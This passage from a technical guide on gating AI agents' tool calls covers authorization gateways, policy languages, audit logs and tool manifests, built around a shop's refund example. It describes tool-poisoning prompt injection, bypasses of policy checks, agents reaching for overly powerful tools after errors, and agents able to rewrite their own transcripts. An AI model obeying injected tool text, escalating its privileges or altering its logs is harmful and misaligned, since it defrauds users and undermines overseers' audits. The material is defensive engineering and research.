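      "destination": "account ending 8812"
    }
  },
  "resource": {
    "type": "order",
    "id": "A-1047",
    "properties": {
      "customer": "C-208",
      "paid": "60.00",
      "already_refunded": "0.00",
      "payment_method": "card ending 4471"
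    }
  },
  "context": {
    "agent": "support-agent",
    "ticket": "T-311",
    "ticket_order": "A-1047"
  }
}
```

In the gateway's request to the decision service, the customer is the subject and the agent is in the context. This follows a draft mapping from MCP to AuthZEN that Baran (2026) describes in *Authorizing MCP tool calls at the gateway or inside the proxy*, a post by a company that sells authorization software. The decision service relies on the gateway to send correct values, so the facts about the order must come from the shop's database. If the gateway copied the $60 from the model's output, an attacker could change it.

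The service replies with `"decision": false` and can add a reason. The gateway records the refusal and notifies the agent, and the payments API never receives the request.

If the agent then proposes refunding $60 to the original card, the check passes. The gateway deducts $60 from the shop's daily refund allowance and writes a log entry. It then attaches the payments token and sends the request. When the reply comes, the gateway adds the outcome to the log and returns the result to the agent.

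These steps add a small delay. On one laptop, Shaw measured a median of 43.9 milliseconds per decision for the hook and 91.8 for the MCP gateway. In Muruaga's system, the authorization check alone took at most 0.24 milliseconds in 99% of cases, without network communication. Judging by this gap, evaluating the rules is probably a small part of the delay, though the two systems differ.

### Two gateways in use

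Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a hosted service for agents. Its gateway accepts OAuth tokens from approved applications and manages a separate set of credentials for the tools behind it. Before forwarding a call, the gateway checks it against rules written in Cedar, a permissions language. AWS states that the gateway refuses any call that no rule permits, and that a rule forbidding a call always overrides one permitting it.

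The rules can refer to the user's identity, the tool's arguments and circumstances such as the time of day. The shop would have to supply the $60 limit from its order database. A log-only mode lets a deployer see what the rules would have refused before enforcing them.

AWS says *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* checks every agent action that goes through the gateway. The shop still has to close the routes that bypass the gateway. AWS also offers limits on request rates and concurrent calls, but these don't cap the total amount refunded.

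Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is open-source software that sits between an MCP client and its servers. It was in public preview in April 2026. It can allow a call, deny it or require approval, and it also checks tool descriptions and results before they reach the agent. Microsoft says the toolkit does not yet detect harmful sequences of calls that are individually allowed. It could therefore miss a refund for an order that the warehouse is already replacing.

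The shop would also have to arrange its network so that calls could not bypass the toolkit. Toyoda and colleagues used the toolkit as the gateway in their experiments, so their findings about bypasses apply to it directly.

### Between the decision and the call

A correct decision does little good if the payments API then receives different arguments from the ones the gateway checked. Suppose a call contains two fields named `amount`, one set to 60 and the other to 2,400. Some programs keep the first value and others the last, so the gateway could approve $60 and the payments API could pay $2,400. The AuthZEN standard recommends unique field names for this reason. The gateway should also build the outgoing request from the values it checked instead of forwarding the original text.

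Large numbers cause a similar problem. Many programs cannot exactly represent every whole number above 2<sup>53</sup>, about nine quadrillion. In Shaw's tests, the hook failed to encode integers of that size or larger and never queried the decision service. With the strict setting, the hook refused the call but left no decision record. With the default setting, it let the call through, and the only trace was an increase in a counter of missing records. Because the agent chooses its own arguments, an attacker could trigger this failure deliberately through an injected instruction.

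A long request can also hide arguments from the check. Baran notes that one gateway reads only a limited amount of each request before asking for a decision. The gateway should refuse requests that exceed this limit, since it can't check the rest.

Shivakumar and colleagues avoid part of the problem by giving the agent references to stored values. For example, the agent proposes to send "result 4" to "address 2". The gate looks up both values, checks them and passes those same values to the tool, so the agent cannot get approval to send a public summary and then send a private report instead.

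The facts can also change after the check. If a refund waits an hour for approval, an employee may refund the order in the meantime. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026) stores a hash, a short fingerprint of the relevant data, when it first checks the call. Just before execution, it compares that hash with a hash of the current data and refuses the call if they differ.

Parallel calls need similar care. Suppose $60 remains in the daily allowance and two agents each request a $60 refund. If both gateway processes read the balance before either one updates it, both refunds go through. The gateway has to check and reduce the balance in one step, for example with a single database command:

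```sql
UPDATE allowance SET remaining = remaining - 60
WHERE name = 'refunds_today' AND remaining >= 60;
```

Only one of the two commands will find enough money. The other changes nothing, and the gateway refuses that refund.

Such races happen in practice. *Token Budgets* (2026) lists 63 incidents in which agents overran a budget, including 11 in which one agent had split work among several. In a reconstruction of the problem, a lock that let only one agent use the counter at a time prevented the overrun in all 30 runs.

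A shared counter does not enforce rules about combinations of calls. If one agent requests a replacement while another requests a refund, each check may find no record of the other call. Muruaga therefore requires the gate to check such calls one at a time. The shop could do this separately for each order, so that one customer's refund doesn't delay another's.

The gateway should send a refund only when it receives an explicit yes. In AuthZEN, a refusal arrives as a successful response containing `false`, while a failure such as a rejected login arrives as an HTTP error. Neither permits the call, and neither does a timeout or an unreadable reply. Software does not always fail closed like this by default, as Oathpost's large-number defect showed. Failing closed means an outage at the decision service stops every refund, so the shop needs a fallback, such as passing refunds to staff.

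A timeout after the gateway has sent the request is different, because the payments company may already have paid. Shivakumar and colleagues deduct the allowance before the tool runs and do not restore it if the tool fails. The shop could do the same and ask the payments company whether it paid before trying again.

### What the log must contain

A useful log lets someone who was not there work out why the gateway allowed or refused a call. For the $2,400 refund, an entry could contain the following:

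| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Identity | Request number and time, customer C-208, the support agent, ticket T-311 |
| Call | Refund tool, order A-1047, $2,400, account ending 8812 |
| Facts used | $60 paid by the card ending 4471, no earlier refund, time of the lookup |
| Rules | Policy version and the result of each rule |
| Decision | Refused, because the amount and destination break the policy |
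| Allowance and approval | Nothing reserved, no approval used |
| Outcome | Not sent to the payments company |

The arguments and facts are easy to leave out of an entry, but a decision can look right even when the gateway sent the wrong question. Shaw made Oathpost drop arguments before asking for a decision. In 97 of 217 cases the decision stayed the same, and the tests detected the fault only by comparing the recorded request with the original. The entry needs the facts because the order may have changed by the time someone investigates. For an allowed call, it should also record what the gateway actually sent and how the service replied.

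The agent must not be able to edit the log. Claude Code and Codex CLI could both rewrite their own session transcripts when approvals were off, so a transcript is poor evidence of what the agent did. Muruaga's gate writes log entries to a separate store and refuses the call if the store is unavailable. Each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so altering or deleting an entry in the middle breaks the chain. Deleting the most recent entries doesn't break it, so someone has to publish the latest hash regularly or keep a copy of it elsewhere to detect such deletions.

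## Vetting external tools and fixing their definitions

The gateway could refuse the $2,400 refund because the shop knew what its refund tool does and which argument sets where the money goes. The shop knows much less about a tool from an outside supplier. At first it has only the tool's definition: the name, description and schema that the supplier's MCP server sends. The model receives the same text, so whoever writes the definition can influence the agent's other calls, even if the agent never uses the tool.

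### Poisoned descriptions

Suppose the shop connects a parcel-tracking server so that its agent can tell customers where their orders are. The tracking tool's description includes a false notice that all refunds must now go to a particular account. The model receives this notice with every ticket, even those unrelated to parcels. If the model follows it, the agent calls the shop's own refund tool to send money to the attacker's account. The tracking server needs no access to the payments company, and its own tool never runs.

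Security researchers call this tool poisoning. It is a form of prompt injection, but a poisoned description can affect every conversation while the server stays connected, not just one as a malicious ticket usually does. The text also appears among the definitions of the shop's genuine tools, which the model needs to make any calls.

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how often models follow such instructions. They took 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers and built 1,348 test cases, each pairing an ordinary user request with one poisoned tool. They placed the poisoned description in the model's context beside the server's genuine tools, sent the request, and recorded the calls the model proposed. An attack counted as successful only if the model proposed using a genuine tool for the attacker's purpose.

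Across 20 model settings, the average attack success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. The most effective attacks, which succeeded 46.7% of the time, changed an argument in a call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email. Attacks meant to make the model call an unrelated tool succeeded 36.7% of the time if the user had asked for the poisoned tool's supposed function, and 26.7% if not. Altered arguments are a problem for the shop because a refund with one changed argument looks much like any other refund.

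Models in this test seldom recognised the attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at under 3%. Most attacks that failed did so because the model ignored the instruction. In another 18.9% of the failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself, which was not a successful attack under the benchmark's rules, though a deployer would probably consider it one. Stronger reasoning didn't help either. Turning on Qwen3-8b's reasoning mode raised the attack success rate from 14.0% to 41.8%.

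### Results on newer models

Those were 2025 models, and some newer ones do far better. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tested 18 models in July 2026 with tools that actually ran. They planted a fake secret in a folder and logged any attempt to send it to a server they controlled. Their 45 attack scenarios succeeded in 22.9% of completed tests overall. The rate was 0.4% for Claude Fable 5, 12.4% for GPT-5.5 and 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro.

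A deployer could reasonably use these figures to choose a model, but a newer version is not always safer. Mistral Large 3's rate was 43.7%, twice that of Mistral Large 2. The attacks also came from published techniques, so some models' training data may have included similar ones. Recognising an attack does not always prevent it. In four of Claude Sonnet 5's ten failures, the model identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the call anyway.

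Shaikh and Montaruli ran the models through OpenAI's API directly and through eleven agent frameworks, which are ready-made software for building agents. None of the frameworks checked descriptions for instructions. The researchers sent five reports of the problem to four organisations, which rejected all five. The developers of LangChain, a popular framework, replied that their library should pass on information exactly as the MCP server supplies it. The maintainers of MCP's software kit answered a report about changed definitions by pointing to "host-side review of tool calls". In practice, this leaves the deployer to check tool definitions and any changes to them.

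An obvious step is to scan descriptions for suspicious text, as Microsoft's toolkit does. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that looked for encoded text, unusual length, and commands followed by tool names or web addresses. It caught 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, six of which merely mentioned a related tool. The scanner missed instructions that were written in other languages or invisible characters, or phrased as company policy, so it might well miss the sentence about refunds. It also missed attacks outside the description, such as those in a tool's results.

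### Definitions that change and names that collide

A careful employee who read the tracking tool's description would notice the sentence about refunds only if it was already there. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server showed a harmless description at installation, then replaced it with a malicious one after the second use. The new description led the agent's MCP client to expose the user's WhatsApp messages from the trusted server without the user's knowledge or approval.

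Even honest suppliers change their tools. The NSA warns that a connected server can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without anyone approving the change. The model may also do little to protect users. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) suggests that agents are less likely to question an instruction from a familiar tool, such as a standard file reader, than from a newly added one.

Duplicate tool names cause a different problem. If the tracking server also offers a tool called `issue_refund`, the host has two definitions under one name, and the agent's call may go to the wrong server. According to the NSA, some systems automatically looked up tool names in public registries or local code, and attackers used matching names to get their own code loaded.

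In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, 14 of the 45 scenarios reused the name of a genuine tool. The Pydantic AI framework blocked these before the model received anything, because it refuses to register duplicate names. Overall, attacks on it succeeded 16.6% of the time, compared with 23% to 26% for nine of the other setups. This protection was incidental, but a deployer can add it deliberately by identifying every tool by its server as well as its name and rejecting duplicates.

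A better model may not solve this. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compared older models with newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, when web pages offered them malicious tools. Some attacks through tool descriptions were less effective on the newer models, but attacks through the way pages register tools worked almost as well as on the older ones.

### Building a tool manifest

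To deal with both changes and collisions, the shop can keep a tool manifest, its own reviewed record of each tool's identity, arguments and effects. The gate decides from this record, whatever definition the server currently sends. The shop can build it as follows:

1. List every tool the agent can reach, including built-in ones such as a shell, and identify each by its server and name.
2. Record what the tool can do: read, send, pay, delete, or some combination of these.
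3. Mark the arguments that decide who or what the call affects, such as a recipient, an account or a file path.
4. Store the exact definition that the reviewer approved, a hash of it, and the version of the server's software.
5. Compare the server's definition with the stored hash at the start of each session, and require a review if they differ.

The entries for the refund tool and an email tool might look like this:

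| | Refund tool | Email tool |
|---|---|---|
| Full name | `payments/issue_refund` | `mail/send_email` |
| Effect | Pays money out | Sends information out |
| Arguments that decide who is affected | `order_id`, `destination` | `to`, `cc` |
| Other arguments to check | `amount` | `subject`, `body`, `attachments` |
| Can the shop undo the call? | Not reliably | No |
| Approved version | Definition hash and server version | Definition hash and server version |

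Suppose the email supplier then adds a `bcc` argument, which sends a hidden copy to another address. A rule that checks only `to` and `cc` would approve a message to the customer even if `bcc` sent a copy to someone else. With the manifest, the new schema no longer matches the stored hash, so the shop finds out about `bcc` before the agent can use it. The reviewer marks it as an argument that decides who is affected, and someone updates the rule.

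The host can give the model the stored, approved description of a tool instead of the server's latest one. If only the description has changed, for example because the supplier corrected a spelling mistake, the agent can keep processing refunds while somebody reviews the new version. The shop can also write its own descriptions from the start, so that the model never sees the supplier's. Neither measure protects against instructions in a tool's results.

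A language model can draft the manifest, but a person should check it. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 classify tools as read, write or administer. An independent reviewer agreed with the labels for 82% of a sample of 150 tools. In most of the disagreements, the reviewer chose "administer" where the study's label was "write". When in doubt, the organization should record the more powerful class.

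### Checking the tool behind the definition

A hash of a tool's definition does not cover the code that runs when the agent calls the tool. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) tested how much evidence a reviewer needs to catch malicious code. It used eight harmless tools and eight malicious ones, made by altering real open-source tools without changing their descriptions. Some of the malicious tools still did their advertised job but also sent documents or database records to an outside server.

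The researchers applied a fixed set of rules to increasing amounts of evidence. With descriptions alone, the rules rejected five of the eight malicious tools and five of the eight harmless ones, which is no better than chance. Accuracy rose to 81% when the researchers added a record of each tool's requests to the operating system, such as requests to open files or network connections, and to 88% when they also ran the tools against imitation services and recorded the effects.

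Reading the source code as well caught one more malicious tool but made the rules reject two harmless ones, which brought accuracy back down to 81%. One was an administrative tool that could run programs and capture the screen, which are legitimate but powerful functions. Even at 88%, the rules admitted all eight harmless tools only with restrictions. The test was small, but it gives good reason to watch what a tool does before approving it. The shop could run the tracking server in an isolated environment with made-up orders and see which files it opens and which addresses it contacts. This can still miss code that runs only under particular conditions.

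If the shop runs the server itself, it can keep using the version it tested. The NSA recommends a local server for private data, and an inventory that records each tool's version, patch history and known security problems. It also notes that many popular MCP servers no longer have active maintainers. If a supplier hosts the server, the supplier can change the code at any time without changing the tool's definition, so the shop should give that server as little data as it can.

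### MCP's tool annotations

An MCP server can label its own tools with annotations. Hungerford, Morrow and Chang (2026), in *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, discuss what these labels can and can't do. The four main ones, with the defaults given by Model Context Protocol (2026), are:

| Annotation | Question it answers | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No |
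| `destructiveHint` | If it makes changes, can they be destructive? | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it reach outside its local environment? | Yes |

By default, a tool without annotations is treated as one that may make destructive changes. But a malicious server can annotate a deletion tool as read-only, and a gate that relied on that annotation would let the call through. The MCP specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Annotations can also carry poisoned text. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, attacks through annotations succeeded 24.3% of the time.

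Even accurate labels are too coarse for the shop's rules. The specification distinguishes destructive changes from additive ones, so a payments company could fairly label a refund non-destructive because it adds a transaction and deletes nothing. Sending an email could be labeled the same way. Neither label identifies the argument that matters, which is `destination` for the refund and `to` for the email.

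Annotations are still useful to the person who writes the manifest. If the supplier labels a tool read-only but a test shows it sending data, the reviewer should find out why. The gate can also tighten a rule in response to a label, for example by holding calls to a tool whose server has started labeling it destructive, but it should never relax a rule for that reason.

### Deciding which tools to expose

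After reviewing a tool, the shop still has to decide whether this agent needs it. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents choose a more powerful tool than a task requires in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 scenarios. Each has three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six can complete the task. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager. It can use the normal HR system, or write directly to the employee database and bypass the usual checks.

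The first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error, and a second call would have worked. The researchers counted how often an agent used a powerful tool before it had tried all the ordinary ones. Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios, and Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%.

Errors caused much of this behaviour. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 it switched to a powerful tool after trying one ordinary tool, and in 35 after trying two. Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help. One such method cut Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's unnecessary use of powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

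Parkinson and colleagues expanded each tool's description with its class and a power rating from 1 to 10. On Qwen3.5-397B, this cut the rate at which the model chose a powerful tool too early from 38.4% to 19.1%. But the share of scenarios in which it used a powerful tool at any point fell only from 77.2% to 73.0%, because it mostly tried the ordinary tools first and then moved on to a powerful one. Adding an instruction to use the least powerful tool, and to retry after an error, reduced that share to 39.3%.

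The shop could use its manifest to supply these labels, but hiding unnecessary tools is more reliable. The support agent needs to look up orders, issue refunds and email customers. If the payments server also offers a general money-transfer tool, the host should leave it out of the model's list and the gate should block any call to it. Then, if the refund tool is temporarily unavailable, the agent can only retry or pass the ticket to staff. An employee who needs transfers for other work can use a separate agent.

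The same approach works for tools that read data. The NSA advises grouping tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle, so that tools for public data are separate from those for health or financial records. For example, an agent that answers questions about opening hours does not need access to the order database.

### Combinations of harmless tools

Some tasks need tools that are dangerous together. In Ravindran and Deochake's main example, one tool reads a database and another updates a project on GitHub. Each is harmless on its own, and the task permits both calls. But if the agent reads private records and then updates the GitHub project, it may copy the records to an outside service. Reviewing either tool alone would not reveal this risk, because the database tool cannot send anything out and the GitHub tool cannot read the records.

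Ravindran and Deochake tested 20 scenarios, 12 with a single call and 8 with several steps. The full rules gave the correct result for all 20. A version without the rules about combinations was still correct on all 12 single-call scenarios but wrongly allowed four of the eight multi-step workflows. The researchers designed the scenarios and rules together, so the perfect score shows that the rules worked as intended but doesn't show whether they would catch unfamiliar combinations.

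The support agent has the same kind of pair, since it reads customer records and sends email. The shop cannot remove either tool, but it can mark in the manifest which tools bring in private data and which send information out. A reviewer can then list each pairing of a tool from the first group with one from the second and decide which transfers the agent's work requires. For example, the agent needs to send an order's status only to the customer who placed it.

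## Writing rules over tools, arguments and earlier calls

The manifest lists the tools the support agent may use and the arguments that decide where money or information goes. The shop still has to write the rules that the gate applies to them. Its refund policy takes one sentence in English, but a version that software can evaluate takes more work. If the shop stops partway, the rule can look complete but still allow refunds that the policy doesn't.

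### Building the refund rule in stages

The simplest rule is a list of the tools the shop lets the agent use. This blocks bank transfers but allows the $2,400 refund, because the refund tool is on the list.

The shop can then limit the arguments. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which only a user named John may process refunds, and only up to $500. This cap stops the $2,400 refund but still allows a $400 refund on the $60 order. It also allows a $60 refund to the account ending 8812, because every customer has a different payment method and a fixed limit can't cover them all.

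Even a simple cap is easy to get slightly wrong. AWS states the requirement as "$500 or less", but its code checks for amounts less than 500 and so refuses a refund of exactly $500. Testing a rule at its exact limit would catch this kind of error.

The rule can instead use the amount and payment method that the gate looks up in the shop's records. With these, the gate can refuse the $400 refund, the refund to the wrong account, and a refund for an order that doesn't belong to the open ticket. But it would still pay a refund for an order the warehouse is already replacing, because the payment record doesn't show the replacement.

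To stop that, the rule needs a condition on earlier calls. The shop records each replacement the agent requests, and the rule refuses a refund for any order that already has one. Repeated claims still get through. A customer could report a broken item every week, and each refund would be for a real order, in the right amount, to the right card.

The shop can deal with this by limiting how often the agent issues refunds, for example to three per customer in 30 days, and passing any further request to staff. Many rule languages can compare numbers but don't keep a count between calls, so other software must do that. Strands Agents, an open-source agent framework, supplies a call count and the hour of the day to its rules with each call, according to Classmethod's *I tried writing tool authorization for Strands Agents with Cedar policies*. The shop needs a count that covers 30 days, which probably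 means another lookup in its records.

### The finished rule

Cedar, the permissions language that AgentCore uses, can express all of these conditions if the gate supplies the facts. A Cedar request has the same four parts as an AuthZEN question, but Cedar calls the subject the principal. The customer is the principal, and the order, with its details from the shop's database, is the resource. The context holds the proposed amount and destination, the ticket's order, and the number of recent refunds. Amounts are in cents because Cedar's `<` and `<=` don't work on decimal numbers.

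```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
) when {
  principal == resource.customer &&
  resource == context.ticket_order &&
  context.amount > 0 &&
  context.amount <= resource.paid - resource.already_refunded &&
  context.refunds_last_30_days < 3
};

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
) unless {
  resource has payment_method &&
  resource has replacement_sent &&
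  context.destination == resource.payment_method &&
  resource.replacement_sent == false
};
```

The table gives the result of each line for the two calls, assuming the customer has had no refunds in the past 30 days.

| Line | $60 to the card ending 4471 | $2,400 to the account ending 8812 |
|---|---|---|
| `principal == resource.customer` | True: C-208 placed the order | True |
| `resource == context.ticket_order` | True: both are A-1047 | True |
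| `context.amount > 0` | True | True |
| `context.amount <= resource.paid - resource.already_refunded` | True: 6,000 is not more than 6,000 | False: 240,000 is more than 6,000 |
| `context.refunds_last_30_days < 3` | True: there are none | True |
| **Does the permission apply?** | Yes | No |
| `resource has payment_method` | True | True |
| `resource has replacement_sent` | True | True |
| `context.destination == resource.payment_method` | True | False |
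| `resource.replacement_sent == false` | True | True |
| **Does the prohibition apply?** | No | Yes |
| **Decision** | Allow | Refuse |

Cedar allows a call only if at least one permission applies and no prohibition does. If the model had proposed sending the $2,400 to the original card, neither the prohibition nor the permission would have applied, so Cedar would have refused the call by default. The `unless` clause only limits the prohibition, so a refund that meets all of the clause's four conditions still needs the permission.

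With default refusal, a person reading the rules only has to understand what they allow. If the payments company adds a tool for issuing store credit, the agent can't use it until somebody at the shop writes a rule allowing it.

Prohibitions override permissions because people keep adding permissions. Suppose a colleague later lets the agent make goodwill refunds of up to $100 but forgets to restrict the destination. Cedar needs only one matching permission to allow a call, so the new permission would bypass every condition in the old one. A prohibition would still block refunds to the wrong account, even if the colleague didn't know about it. Conditions that must always hold therefore belong in a prohibition. Because prohibitions take precedence, the shop can also stop every tool during an incident with a single unconditional `forbid`, as AWS suggests.

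Prohibitions also make refusals easier to explain. Cedar's response lists the rules that determined the decision, but that list is empty for a default refusal, so the log would not show whether the amount, the ticket or the number of refunds was the problem.

The two `has` lines make the prohibition apply when a field is missing, for example because the lookup failed. If the shop had written the prohibition as `when { resource.replacement_sent }`, a missing field would cause an error, and Cedar ignores rules that produce errors. The agent could then refund an order that the warehouse was replacing.

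Cedar's designers chose to skip rules that cause errors so that adding one faulty rule to a hundred working ones would not stop an application from serving anyone. Skipping is still the only option in Cedar 4.11.0. That is reasonable for a photo-sharing site but not for payments. Cedar lists the errors in its response, so the shop's gate can refuse any call that produces one.

Deployers can find some mistakes before a rule takes effect. AgentCore checks each new rule against the tools' schemas and analyses it together with the existing rules. AWS says that when a deployer describes a rule in plain English, the analysis can detect when the resulting code is too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. It would probably miss the $500 slip, though, because a limit of less than $500 is also a sensible rule.

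The finished rule would not run in AgentCore as written. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, the only context available to a rule there is the tool's arguments, so it can't check what the customer paid. The shop would have to make that comparison elsewhere, such as in its own refund tool.

### Rego and Progent

Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent decision service, can work with any structured data. The shop could pass in a list of the customer's past refunds, and the rule itself could select those from the last 30 days and count them. The price of this flexibility is that the author has to decide how the rules combine. A shortened version of the refund rule might be:

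```
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.amount <= input.order.paid - input.order.already_refunded
    not deny
}

deny if input.order.replacement_sent
```

The first line refuses by default, and `not deny` makes the prohibition take precedence. If the author leaves out `not deny`, the prohibition has no effect on `allow`. Rego has the same problem with missing fields as Cedar. If `replacement_sent` has no value, the `deny` rule has no result, so `not deny` is true and the refund passes.

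*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a much narrower language. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments, such as a maximum, a list of accepted values or a text pattern. Progent applies prohibitions first and refuses any call that no rule allows. A rule can also specify whether, after a refusal, the software stops the agent, asks the user, or returns a message that helps the agent try something else.

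Progent's rules can't refer to earlier calls. Instead, a language model writes rules for the task and revises them as the agent gathers more information. For example, once the agent has looked up the user's name on Slack, the revised rule allows messages only to that name. But the model reads tool results when it revises the rules, so an instruction injected into those results could cause it to loosen them.

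Progent guards against this by comparing the old and new policies. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that a policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that every call the new policy allows was already allowed under the old one. To check this, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The solver looks for a call that P′ allows and P refuses.

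Suppose the current rule allows refunds of up to $60 to the card ending 4471. Lowering the limit to $50 only reduces the set of allowed calls, so the change takes effect. If the model lowers the limit to $50 but also drops the condition on the destination, the solver can find a call that the new rule allows and the old one blocked, such as a $40 refund to the account ending 8812. Progent then requires approval. The deployer can have a person decide or set Progent to refuse or accept such changes automatically, but accepting them all removes the protection.

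### Rules over a graph of events

Rules that depend on earlier calls are harder to write when information passes through several steps or several agents. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE (originally called PCAS), a system for such cases. It records messages, tool calls and tool results as points in a graph, with an arrow from each event to the events that depend on it. Before a call runs, FORGE follows the arrows backwards to find everything that led to the call, including events in other agents' conversations, and applies the rules to that history.

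FORGE's rules are in Datalog, a logic language that derives new facts from existing ones. The shop's rule on replacements might look like this:

```
Deny(a) :-
    Actions(a),
    is_tool(a, "issue_refund"),
    ReplacementSent(tool_arg(a, "order_id")).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", and the commas mean "and". Another rule would derive `ReplacementSent` from the results of earlier calls to the warehouse.

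Datalog rules can refer to themselves, which lets FORGE follow a chain of dependencies of any length. If an email depends on a summary and the summary depends on a secret file, then the email depends on the secret file. Palumbo and colleagues point out that Cedar can't follow such a chain. Rego has a built-in function for finding connected points in a graph, but it doesn't let policy writers define recursive rules. Datalog evaluation also always finishes in polynomial time, which is important for a check that delays every call.

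One of their deployments uses the graph to control a coding agent. The agent may publish code only if a security scan has passed after every edit. A scan run before an edit doesn't count, because it doesn't depend on that edit. In their example, the agent writes a search function vulnerable to SQL injection. The ordinary tests pass, and the agent tries to publish. FORGE blocks the attempt and requests a scan, which finds the flaw. The agent then fixes it and publishes the corrected code.

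The graph may still lack information the shop needs. FORGE bases its decision on the events that led to the proposed call. If a different agent arranged the replacement in an unrelated conversation, those events might not include it, and the gate would still have to check the order database. FORGE also has no built-in support for time, so whoever writes a rule limiting refunds to three in 30 days must write the timestamp comparison themselves.

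| | Cedar | Rego | Progent | FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts a rule can use | Caller, action, resource and supplied context | Any structured data | Tool name and arguments | Messages, calls, results and their connections |
| Earlier calls | Only as supplied facts | Only as supplied data, which a rule can search and count | Only by revising the rules between calls | Directly, through any number of steps |
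| When rules conflict | Prohibition wins | The author decides | Prohibition wins | Prohibition wins |
| Analysis | Tools can find rules that are too broad, too strict or impossible to satisfy | Type checks and unit tests | A solver shows whether a change allows any new call | Evaluation is certain to finish |

Cedar with good lookups is probably enough for the refund rule, because the order record can hold the result of each earlier call. A graph is more useful when a rule depends on what the agent has read.

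Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service conversations with airline and retail policies. An early test used six tasks they chose because agents tend to break the policy on them, and the share of trials that passed rose from 48% to 93%. The gain is much smaller in the later version, which covers all 50 airline and 114 retail tasks, with three models and four trials per task.

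| Cases (a task with one model) | Number | Success without FORGE | Success with FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, FORGE refused a call | 33 | 38.6% | 69.7% |
| Airline, no refusals | 117 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| Retail, FORGE refused a call | 72 | 74.0% | 82.3% |
| Retail, no refusals | 270 | 89.5% | 88.8% |

Weighted by the number of cases, success rose from about 75% to 81% for the airline and from 86% to 87% for the retailer. These gains are a better guide to what a deployer might see than the jump from 48% to 93%. They are still encouraging, since a gate that only hindered the agent would have lowered the scores.

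Several of the retail rules closely resemble the shop's. Refunds must go to the original payment method or to a gift card on the customer's profile, and FORGE refused 24 calls that would have sent a refund elsewhere. The rules also block further changes to an order after a successful cancellation, return or exchange.

### Permissions that run out

The refund rule relies on a count that other software keeps, whereas Agenra, the gate by Shivakumar and colleagues, builds the limit into each permission as a quota. The quota is one use by default, and each allowed call counts against it. Each call needs a permission from both the user's list and the application's list. If the user's list allows two emails but the application's allows one, the gate blocks the second.

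Agenra searches each list in order and applies the first matching permission with uses left, so an early call can use up a permission that a later call needs. Suppose a task may delete record A once and record B once. The first permission covers one deletion of B, and the second covers one deletion of A. Someone then widens the first permission to cover either record.

| Calls | Original permissions | After widening the first |
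|---|---|---|
| Delete A, then B | A uses the second and B uses the first. Both succeed. | A uses the first. The second doesn't cover B, so the gate refuses it. |
| Delete B, then A | B uses the first and A uses the second. Both succeed. | The same. |
| Delete A, then A again | The first attempt uses the second permission. The gate refuses the repeat. | The attempts use one permission each. Both succeed. |

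The wider permission blocks a legitimate deletion and allows a forbidden one. A reviewer could easily miss this, because the list still has a permission for each record and deleting B and then A still works in a test. The shop could make the same mistake if each ticket allowed one replacement and one refund, and somebody extended the replacement permission to cover refunds.

A better rule for choosing permissions doesn't always help, because the gate has to choose before the agent makes its next request. Suppose one permission covers one deletion of either A or B, another covers one deletion of either A or C, and the agent begins by deleting A. The gate then can't allow B later if it used the first permission, or C if it used the second. Barth and Mitchell proved this in 2006 for digital-rights licences, such as permission to play a song a fixed number of times.

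The shop can avoid most of this trouble by keeping a separate count for each order, as `already_refunded` does, so that a refund for one order never uses up another order's allowance. A shared quota makes more sense when the resource is shared, like the daily refund allowance.

### Checking a change to the rules

Shivakumar and colleagues built a check for changes to these permissions. It tries to prove that every sequence of calls the old permissions allowed would still succeed under the new ones. Raising a quota, adding a permission at the end of the list, or swapping two neighbouring permissions that never cover the same call cannot break a sequence that was allowed before. For other changes, Agenra tracks how many uses remain under each version and checks that the new permissions can cover a call whenever the old ones could.

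The researchers tried the check on 51 revisions, including all 24 possible orders of a list of four permissions. It certified all 21 revisions that preserved the existing workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. The researchers wrote these revisions themselves, so the result doesn't show how many real changes the check could certify. A change that fails the check may still be harmless, because the method can't prove that every safe change is safe.

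They also certified one real change, in which the open-source app builder Dyad raised its quota of free agent messages from five to ten. Even this simple case did not match the Agenra model exactly, because Dyad restores the quota when a message fails and resets it after a period of time, while the model does neither.

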